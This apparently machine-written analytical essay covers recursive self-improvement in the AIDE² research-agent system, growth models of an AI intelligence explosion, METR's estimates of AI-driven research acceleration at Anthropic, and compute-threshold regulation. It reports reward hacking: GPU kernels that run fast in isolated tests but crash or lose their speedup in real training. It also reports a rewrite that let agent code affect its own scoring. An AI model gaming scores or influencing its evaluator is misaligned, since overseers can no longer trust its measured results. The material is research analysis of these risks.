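The outer loop improves the research agent's code. A second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the best one so far. If the new version gets a higher grade, it replaces the old one. The tasks cover machine learning, programming problems that call for good heuristics, and the design of harnesses for other agents.

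Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash ran the inner one. With these budgets, Flash matched or slightly outperformed more expensive models. Testing a rewrite cost much more than writing it, so Srikanth and colleagues could afford a stronger model for the writing.

The inner agent began as AIDE₀, a stripped-down version of AIDE. The outer agent was Weco's production agent, which its engineers had worked on for two years. The outer agent could rewrite how the inner agent chose a program to build on, what its prompts contained, what it remembered and which solution it submitted. It could not change itself, the language models, the budgets or the rule for accepting rewrites. AIDE² is therefore at step 4 of the five-step scale, like EvoX.

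Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. The main run does not meet the stricter definition, because the production agent did all the rewriting.

The agent was also not fully separated from its evaluator. One task's scoring script failed on every test case if any single case failed, and one rewrite gave the research agent a patch that prevented this. The patch looks like a legitimate repair, and Srikanth and colleagues note that the system fixed the fault instead of exploiting it. But code inside the agent could evidently affect how the system scored it, and some of the rise in grade may come from fewer crashes.

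### Seven improvements in 99 attempts

The system accepted 7 of 99 proposed rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while the production agent scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the current best on the public scores, so hiding the private scores made a difference.

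A string of records is weak evidence of progress by itself. Suppose 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck. The second would have a 1 in 2 chance of beating the first, the third a 1 in 3 chance of beating both, and so on. The expected number of new records would be 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, which is close to the three runs' average of 4.3. The size of the rise, 0.075, is more convincing because it is about ten times the differences that Srikanth and colleagues dismiss as noise. Results on other benchmarks are better evidence still.

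The seven improvements took 2, 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps to find, and the last 14 proposals produced none. Progress did not speed up, but this run could not test whether a better research agent would find the next improvement sooner, because the same production agent wrote every proposal. Each improvement also raised the grade that the next rewrite had to beat.

### The search policy it found

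AIDE₀ is greedy and always works on the program with the highest score. On one programming problem, nearly all of its first 60 solutions descended from a single draft.

AIDE₈₅, the version accepted at step 85, uses five drafting strategies: conservative, aggressive rewrite, ensemble, tuned specialist and robust simple. Each draft carries the label of its strategy, and programs derived from it inherit the label. At each step, the agent chooses a strategy and edits the best program with that label. It makes 70 percent of these choices with the bandit rule UCB1 and the rest at random, favouring strategies whose best program has a high score. Every five steps, it also takes the best program overall and edits it under a different strategy, which Srikanth and colleagues call a fork.

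Suppose the best program scores 0.80 and is "conservative", while the best "aggressive rewrite" scores 0.74. AIDE₀ would edit the 0.80 program until something beat it. AIDE₈₅ divides its effort between the two, and a fork might try an aggressive rewrite of the 0.80 program. If small adjustments have stopped helping, the fork changes the approach without throwing away the best solution.

A step 4 process wrote the policy, but the policy is only at step 3 of the scale because it selects from a fixed set of options. Its components are also familiar. Language models wrote bandit rules in Bilevel Autoresearch and Hyperagents too, presumably because UCB1 is well known.

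The system tried and rejected many other standard methods. Compared with the best agent at the time, separate "island" populations lowered the grade by 0.021, exploring more after a stall lowered it by 0.040, and a more elaborate bandit rule lowered it by 0.080. Passing scores up the tree from later programs to their ancestors lowered it by only 0.004, which is within the noise. These results are weak evidence against the methods themselves, since each depends on one or a few implementations. AdaptiveSearch, for instance, explores more after a stall and came first on FML-bench.

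Srikanth and colleagues value the new policy because it maintains a variety of approaches. However, Zou and colleagues found no significant association between the diversity of an agent's solutions and its final performance on FML-bench. Early convergence and exploration in a consistent direction were associated with better results. These are correlations among other agents, so they don't rule out that variety helped here, but they are a reason to look for other causes of the gains.

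### Changes to memory

The rewrites also changed how much of the agent's earlier work goes into its prompts. When AIDE₀ drafts or improves a program, it puts every earlier program and its output into the prompt, so the prompts keep growing. AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary of the starting program and recent attempts. If at least 15 percent of its programs have bugs, it also includes up to three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 times shorter than AIDE₀'s on MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle contests, and about 50 times shorter on FML-bench.

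Shorter prompts cost less, so an agent with a dollar budget can take more steps. AIDE₈₅ might therefore have improved even with the old greedy policy. Srikanth and colleagues say they do not know which parts of the agent drive its performance and which are leftovers from earlier rewrites. At least one part, a penalty meant to stop the agent submitting a solution that had scored well by luck, never changed which solution the agent chose in the held-out tests.

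FML-bench limited agents to 100 steps instead of a dollar amount, so extra steps cannot explain why AIDE₈₅ still beat AIDE₀ on it, by 0.199 to 0.150. But shorter prompts may also help a model work better, and 5 of AIDE₀'s 54 runs ended early because the prompt exceeded the model's limit. Separating the effects of search policy and memory would require four agents, one for each combination of old or new search policy and old or new memory.

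### Separating the policy from the operators

Toledo and colleagues came closer to such a test in 2025 by varying the original AIDE's search policy and operators separately. The operators included drafting, debugging, improving and a memory of past attempts. The agents had 24 hours for each of 22 MLE-bench contests, and those using the main language model, DeepSeek R1, attempted each contest 20 times.

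They first kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy policy with either evolutionary search or Monte Carlo tree search. Monte Carlo tree search follows the branch with the highest average score plus a bonus for branches it has seldom visited, much as UCB1 does. They tried three sizes of bonus, including zero, and the share of attempts that earned a medal hardly changed. Evolutionary search showed no advantage either. Removing the memory made almost no difference.

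They then wrote better operators, which ask for simple ideas first and more complex ones later, encourage the model to reason at length, and show it only the most relevant earlier attempts. With greedy search, these operators raised the medal rate from 39.8 to 45.5 percent. A better search policy helped only once the operators were good enough, and tree search then raised the rate to 47.7 percent. The new operators therefore account for about 70 percent of the total gain.

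The best policy also depended on how long the agents ran. All the policies performed about equally after 10 hours and differed clearly only after 19. In a 90-hour experiment, tree search began to overfit at around 50 hours: its public scores kept rising while its results on hidden data got worse. Greedy search kept improving until it peaked at about 53 percent, then declined too.

Overfitting hurt the agents' results more than the better policy improved them. If the agents could have picked their final solution by its hidden test score, the medal rate would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points. This supports using private scores to choose between agents in AIDE², although the inner agent still has to pick its submission without them.

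These results suggest that the memory and prompt changes in AIDE₈₅ may matter more than its bandit rule. The comparison is loose because Toledo and colleagues limited time instead of money, and saving money on prompts helps less when spending isn't limited. A newer language model can matter more than either. *MARS* (2026) reports that its framework's medal rate on the same contests was 40.9 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56.1 percent with Gemini 3 Pro.

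### Four held-out benchmarks

Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four benchmarks that played no part in choosing rewrites. ALE-Bench consists of optimisation problems from programming contests. On MLE-bench, the score is the agent's average percentile. WeatherBench 2 supplies the data for a task in which agents improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that AIDE² had not met. The table gives averages with one standard error, and higher is better:

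| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀ | 1,536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.150 ± 0.009 |
| AIDE₄₇ | 1,713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.197 ± 0.012 |
| AIDE₈₅ | 1,790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.199 ± 0.011 |
| Production agent | 1,511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 0.196 ± 0.010 |

Both improved agents beat AIDE₀ on all four benchmarks, so the improvement extended beyond the tasks used to select the rewrites. Most of the gain came by step 47, after which only the ALE-Bench score clearly rose.

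AIDE₈₅'s advantage over the production agent varies more across benchmarks. It is large on ALE-Bench, but the production agent did no better there than AIDE₀, so it was a weak baseline for that kind of problem. On FML-bench the two are level, and on MLE-bench AIDE₈₅ leads by about one standard error. The weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. Both improved agents found the same kind of numerical change in all three runs, while AIDE₀ and the production agent each came close at most once.

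Srikanth and colleagues also compare the production agent with the six agents that Zou and colleagues first tested on FML-bench, and it beats them all. They leave out AdaptiveSearch because Zou and colleagues introduced it along with the benchmark. AdaptiveSearch, a simple rule written by people, scored 0.208, slightly higher than the 0.199 of AIDE₈₅, the product of the eight-day run. The gap is within the noise, and AdaptiveSearch was inspired by the same tasks.

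The new harness also helped other language models. With a budget of $20 per run on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash in AIDE₈₅ scored 1,858, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 in AIDE₀ scored 1,796. Part of the new harness's advantage came from avoiding a failure that affected 48 of AIDE₀'s runs at this budget, which stopped when the prompt became too long. On MLE-bench, AIDE₈₅ made almost no difference to Fable 5.

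### Less reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Srikanth and colleagues tested for it with GPU kernels, small programs that carry out a neural network's calculations on a graphics processor. The agents tried to speed up kernels in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to see whether the speedup persisted.

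A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup there. For example, a kernel that is 50 percent faster alone but 10 percent faster in training would count. The reward-hacking rate fell from 55 percent for AIDE₀ to 39 percent for AIDE₄₇ and 32 percent for AIDE₈₅. The production agent's rate was 39 percent. In its first announcement, in July, Weco reported a similar fall, from 63 to 34 percent, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026).

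The test used 38 pairings of a kernel with a training program. The rate fell from 21 of these pairings to 12, and AIDE₈₅ did better than the production agent by a net three pairings. The measure also doesn't distinguish between exploiting a test and honestly writing a kernel that happens to work poorly elsewhere. An agent could even lower its rate by finding fewer speedups of any kind.

Still, the fall is notable because no kernel task influenced which rewrites were kept. Private scoring may have favoured agents whose solutions hold up outside the public test. A more direct cause could be an instruction that one rewrite added to every prompt for writing code, which reminds the model that solutions will be scored on private data and tells it to prefer robust ones. Srikanth and colleagues did not test which rewrites caused the fall. If this instruction caused most of it, people could get the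 same benefit by adding the instruction to any agent.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues looked for compounding with what they call the ignition test. They replaced the production agent in the outer loop with AIDE₄₇, the best agent it had discovered after 50 steps. For comparison, they also let the production agent continue. Both outer agents began by rewriting AIDE₄₇, and each had three runs of 50 steps.

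The runs led by AIDE₄₇ ended with an average grade of 0.780, and those led by the production agent averaged 0.782. This difference is smaller than the noise between single grades, which is 0.004 to 0.007. AIDE₄₇ may have been faster, since its average curve levelled off after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production agent. A real speedup would save a lot of money, because testing rewrites is the main expense. But Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs too few to establish a difference in either speed or final grade.

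The inner agent's results vary from run to run, so a lucky grade can make the outer loop accept a worse agent, which every later rewrite then builds on. The comparison also has only three runs on each side, which limits the strength of the evidence, as it did in Bilevel Autoresearch.

The starting point may also have hidden a difference between the two outer agents. Both averages are very close to the main run's final 0.778, so the agents may have been approaching the highest grade this method can reach on these tasks. They would then score about the same even if one were the better improver. The test in Hyperagents moved an improver to a new task, which left more room for a difference to appear.

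The result shows that AIDE₄₇ can run the outer loop without an obvious loss of quality. It had clearly beaten the production agent on ALE-Bench and MLE-bench, but this advantage at research tasks did not make it detectably better at improving research agents. According to Noqta, Weco said in July that it did not believe the current system was near an intelligence explosion.

Srikanth and colleagues say that a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive. The number of runs needed depends on how much the final grades vary between runs. If their standard deviation were 0.01, for example, the average grades of two equally good outer agents with three runs each would differ by more than 0.008 about a third of the time. Detecting a true advantage of 0.01 with 80 percent probability would take about 16 runs for each agent. At the main run's pace, 50 steps take about four days, so 32 runs of that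 length would take about 128 days one after another, or about four days in parallel with 32 times the computing power.

The final agents would also need tests on the held-out benchmarks, since the outer loop selects agents by their grades. Under Srikanth and colleagues' spending limits, testing one agent on ALE-Bench, MLE-bench and the weather task would cost up to $875, and testing 32 agents would cost up to $28,000. FML-bench would cost extra. Starting both sides from AIDE₀ would leave more room for improvement. Counting the steps each side needs to reach a fixed grade would measure speed directly.

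## Whether better searching makes later progress faster

The ignition test was too small to rule out that a better research agent is also slightly better at improving research agents. Even a small effect could matter if it recurred in every round. A growth model shows how large the effect would have to be to matter, and recent measurements at AI companies provide some evidence of whether progress is already speeding up.

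### One-off, steady and accelerating gains

Suppose a system improves itself once per round and every round takes the same time. Several quite different patterns would count as self-improvement. In this invented example, each begins with a gain of 10 percent from a starting level of 1:

| Gain in each round | Level after 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent once, then nothing | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
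| 10, 5, 2.5 percent and so on, halving each time | 1.16 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 10 percent every time | 1.21 | 2.59 | 6.73 |
| 10, 11, 12.1 percent and so on, a tenth larger each time | 1.22 | 4.36 | 134 |

If the gain starts at 10 percent and halves each round, the system keeps improving but never exceeds about 1.21 times its starting level. With a constant 10 percent gain, there is no ceiling, but the system isn't getting better at improving, because each round still adds only 10 percent. An intelligence explosion requires the percentage to rise. After two rounds, a system with a constant gain and one with a rising gain are less than 1 percent apart, so a short experiment can't distinguish them.

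### A growth model

Let A stand for the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed stock of chips. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, so that research labour is proportional to A. Then

growth rate of A = c × A^λ × A^(−β) = c × A^(λ−β).

Here λ is the return to labour, which is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for experiments. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and c is a constant. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

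Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, which are illustrative values, not estimates. When A doubles, the extra labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or 1.41, while harder ideas multiply it by 2^(−0.8), or 0.57. The growth rate therefore falls to 0.81 of its previous value, and each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the one before.

A fixed menu of search strategies raises c once. In the worked example of smooth and rugged regions, choosing perfectly between refinements and rewrites gave 35 percent more successes. If c rises by 35 percent, every doubling takes about a quarter less time, but each still takes 23 percent longer than the last. After about one and a half doublings, growth has slowed to the rate it had before the menu.

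The result can differ if the strategies keep getting better as the system becomes more capable. If the productivity of the search rises as A^μ, the growth rate becomes c × A^(λ+μ−β). The last column of this table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| μ | Exponent λ+μ−β | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Time for the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | × 0.81 | 78 months |
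| 0.1 | −0.2 | × 0.87 | 42 months |
| 0.4 | +0.1 | × 1.07 | 6.4 months |

With μ = 0.1, each doubling of A makes the search 7 percent more productive. The system does improve how it improves, but growth still slows down. With these numbers, growth speeds up only if μ is above 0.3, which means each doubling makes the search at least 23 percent more productive. At μ = 0.4, the formula gives an infinite A after about 15 years, so it must stop being accurate before then.

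A system's place on the five-step scale does not determine μ. Systems that tune or select strategies eventually exhaust what people gave them, so μ falls to zero. Systems that write strategies can have a positive μ only if whatever writes the strategies also improves, which does not happen within a run of EvoX. The model already counts a more capable AI as more labour, so μ should include only gains beyond that, to avoid counting the same gain twice.

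Neither the ignition test nor the compounding test in Hyperagents detected a positive μ, and both were too imprecise to show whether μ is above or below a threshold like 0.3. EURISKO's history suggests a large β, because its ideas became harder to express as it moved away from Lenat's original vocabulary.

### A toy model with sudden jumps

The growth model is smooth, but progress could also come in jumps. niplav's *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* simulates an AI that searches for stronger optimisation algorithms and then becomes the best one it finds.

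The simulation represents possible algorithms as points on a landscape, where a point's height is its "optimization power", or how well that algorithm can search. The AI's intelligence is the height of its current point multiplied by its resources, which grow by 0.1 percent per step. In each step, the AI moves to a higher neighbouring point if there is one, then examines every point within a certain distance and jumps to the highest. A more intelligent AI can look further, and in niplav's code the number of points it examines grows with the square of its intelligence.

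Suppose the landscape is a line and the AI is on a hill of height 20, so it can see 400 points in each direction. A hill of height 200 lies 600 points away. Little changes for about 200 steps, until the AI's growing resources let it see that far. It then jumps to the taller hill, its intelligence rises from 24 to 245, and it can see 60,000 points in each direction.

niplav generated 14 landscapes with one to eight dimensions and ran the simulation once on each. Nine runs had at least one sudden jump after the first step, and one of these jumps made the AI about 16 times more intelligent. But the heights had a maximum of roughly 256, so every run eventually ran out of better algorithms. In one run, the AI reached a height of 246 by the fourth step and from then on improved only by the 0.1 percent that came from extra resources.

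niplav lists several weaknesses. Real algorithms don't lie on a grid, and most random programs would have no optimization power at all, whereas the method that generated these landscapes almost never assigns a value of zero. Fourteen runs are also very few. In a later comment, niplav no longer endorses the post much.

Another problem is that the simulation's code makes the AI's reach grow with its intelligence, which amounts to assuming the large μ that the simulation would need to demonstrate. The AI also learns the exact height of every point it examines without using any resources, whereas tests in AIDE² were resource-intensive and noisy. The simulation does show that a long period without progress doesn't necessarily mean a search has reached its limit.

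### The case for an explosion

Yudkowsky set out the general argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It depends on the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. If these returns are high enough, each round of improvement makes a larger one possible.

Part of his evidence comes from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, and he sees no sign that evolution needed more and more time for each further gain in intelligence. He also argues that the history of technology understates what AI could do, because human researchers' brains did not get faster when they designed faster computers, while an AI doing the same work would speed up with each generation.

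The evolutionary evidence suggests that β in the growth model was small between apes and humans. It provides little information about λ or μ, because natural selection did not use the brains it produced to design the next ones. It is also unclear whether ideas in AI research get harder to find at the same rate as improvements to brains did.

Forethought, a research organisation, has tried to estimate the relevant quantity from AI's own history. Its researchers use a parameter r, and Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a common way to estimate it:

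r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a model achieves with a given amount of computing. The formula follows from the growth model, in which human researchers make steady progress only if growth in their number exactly offsets the growing difficulty of ideas. This means λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of A, so A grows λ/β times as fast as labour. If r is above 1, AI that does its own research improves at an increasing rate even with a fixed stock of chips. The illustrative numbers above give an r of 0.63 without improving strategies, 0.75 with μ = 0.1 and 1.13 with μ = 0.4.

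In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) used a central value of about 1.2 for r. They estimated a 60 percent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These forecasts depend heavily on r, and its central value is close to the threshold. A historical estimate of r also includes the gains human researchers made from better search methods during that period, so adding a separate μ would again count some gains twice.

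### Limits from computing power

One objection to these estimates is that many new algorithms help mainly because companies use them on a larger scale. Davidson's example is "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of a network for each input. In his invented figures, it makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. If a company discovers it while its models are small and then scales them up, most of the apparent algorithmic progress comes from the extra computing power. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power would hardly grow, so this part of the gain would disappear.

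Davidson thinks the correction is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and computing grows little in that time. In another invented example, a company's new algorithms appear about 3.3 times as efficient as last year's when it tests them on this year's larger training run, but they are only 2.5 times as efficient on last year's amount of computing. Growth rates add up in logarithms, and on that scale the correction reduces the measured progress by about 24 percent. That would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.91. A correction that looks modest could therefore still decide whether r is above 1, so Davidson's call for AI companies to publish their own measurements seems well founded.

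Experiments also need computing power. If AI makes researchers ten times faster but they still wait for the same training runs, progress may increase much less than tenfold. For example, Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini, made one of the calculations used in Gemini's training 23 percent faster. This shortened the overall training time by 1 percent, which implies that the calculation took only about 5 percent of that time and that speeding it up further could not have saved more than that.

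This is also an actual case of an AI system improving the process that produces it, though the loop is slow. Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate and say that feedback from one version of AlphaEvolve to the next takes months. A 1 percent cut in training time is a one-off gain unless AlphaEvolve keeps finding further cuts.

Better search strategies may relieve this bottleneck more than faster researchers do. A strategy that finds an improvement in 20 experiments instead of 40 halves the computing needed. These savings must have a limit, because every new idea needs some testing, but nobody has measured how close current strategies are to it.

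### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has tried to measure whether AI is already speeding up AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, staffing and AI use, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

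The public part of the assessment relies mainly on the AECI index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled in speed, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

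Readers cannot check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help its competitors. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which are needed to estimate r or β. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

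Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August, it told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of the same document that the true factor exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of July 2026 posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

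A doubling in speed could be a one-off change, and something similar has happened before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On Epoch AI's main index, the rate of progress rose by 90 percent in April 2024. A new training method can therefore nearly double the pace of progress without a feedback loop in which each gain speeds up the next.

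METR compares the average rate in two periods, so we can't tell from its figure whether the rate is still rising. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at the release of Claude Mythos, with the same rate before and after it. The case for a faster rate depends on including models that Anthropic used internally. A third period with an even higher rate would be better evidence of compounding.

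Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that even if the rate of progress doubles and then stays constant, AI's help must be growing. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster. The number of human researchers is not growing any faster than before, so AI must contribute more and more to maintain the new pace. In the growth model, this would mean that the feedback from better AI roughly cancels out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which is a stronger effect than a one-off gain but not yet acceleration.

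### How much of it comes from AI

Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must have become. A model's capability depends on its algorithms and the computing used to train it. If each had contributed equally to past progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress with no change in the growth of computing. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as computing, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

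Researchers also need computing for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as in the growth model with λ = 0.5, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. To allow for some uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 for labour. She then raises this to about 10, because ideas have become harder to find since the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12.

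More direct measurements give smaller numbers, although they measure different things. Kwa (2026), also of METR, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He adds that some of his colleagues disagree.

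METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised trial in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The trial did not compare either model with working unaided, so the total speed-up from AI could be much larger. But the task had a clear numerical goal, and AI already does best at that kind of work.

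METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the contributions add up, progress that is now 1.9 times the old rate would have been about 1.2 times that rate without AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

That leaves the computing used for research experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them more computing as well. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

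(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If both inputs rise to 2.5 times their old trend, progress does too, and labour accounts for 55 percent of the logarithmic increase. Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent after allowing for research compute.

Anthropic has been buying more computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. But steady growth of this kind better explains why progress is fast than why it is speeding up. Tadepalli's account requires the computing available for research to have grown more quickly than before, and total spending doesn't show whether it did.

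Tadepalli's point matters most for whether software alone could drive an explosion. If AI made researchers faster and Anthropic responded by buying more chips, progress would speed up, but only the part of the speedup that came from labour and better methods would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

The assessment also concerns a company whose staff use AI tools, not a system that improves itself. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although some researchers saw early signs that this could change soon. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey published in September, reports more modest progress in systems that do run their own loop. These systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones. The survey concludes that no study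 has yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement, and it names the quality of feedback, interactions between updates and the lack of independent validation as the main obstacles. The experiments with AIDE² and Hyperagents fit this description.

These findings are compatible, because a company can double its pace by having AI write code, run experiments and suggest ideas while people still choose the goals and interpret the results. It is unknown whether intermediate systems, such as research agents that rewrite their own search strategies, contributed much to Anthropic's acceleration. The public version of METR's assessment does not break down the speed-up by stage of training or by search method.

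### Why limits on training compute can miss these gains

Some laws and proposals apply only to AI models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, often 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Such a rule is simple to apply, but a company that finds better algorithms can build a more capable model without reaching the threshold.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and considers training compute an inadequate guide to what a model can do.

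His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish also expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little.

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations helps only for a while. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and algorithms become three times as efficient every year, it will take 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and about 10²⁵ after 2.1 years. If algorithms became ten times as efficient every year, a rate Davidson has heard rumoured, the lower threshold would last one year. It would last less time if search methods also improved and the gains compounded.

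The same arithmetic affects international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, worries that clusters too small to monitor may soon be enough to produce dangerous capabilities, or may already be. Vladimir Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing those capabilities need. He guesses that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer algorithms are about three times as efficient, so a model of that level would still need about 10²⁶.

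Rules about training compute don't apply to harness improvements, because these involve no training. Such rules would treat AIDE₀ and AIDE₈₅ alike, even though AIDE₈₅, the rewritten harness, let a cheap model outscore a much stronger one on ALE-Bench.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for tracking progress. Unlike a count of operations, pretraining loss reflects gains in pretraining efficiency.

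But Kaplan points out that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital gives his figures for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also warns that limiting only the loss could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks.

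Progress can appear to be accelerating when measured by loss but not when measured by capability. Radar Digital reports that METR estimates the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of capability showed no comparable change. Researchers disagree about why.

Another option is to limit all the computing a company uses to improve its models, including experiments. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition of what would count toward this limit, which leaves companies free to use the rest of their computing for safety research and products. This limit would cover the outer loops of systems like AIDE², which a limit on single training runs does not. But a better search strategy finds more improvements with the same number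 of experiments, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit to hold progress at a given pace.

According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes combining measurements of what the finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how large a part AI plays in developing its successors. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. The combined measurements would reflect gains from any source, including better search, but they would depend on tests that remain hard enough to show a difference. METR already finds that Anthropic's models are approaching the maximum scores on many of its benchmarks.
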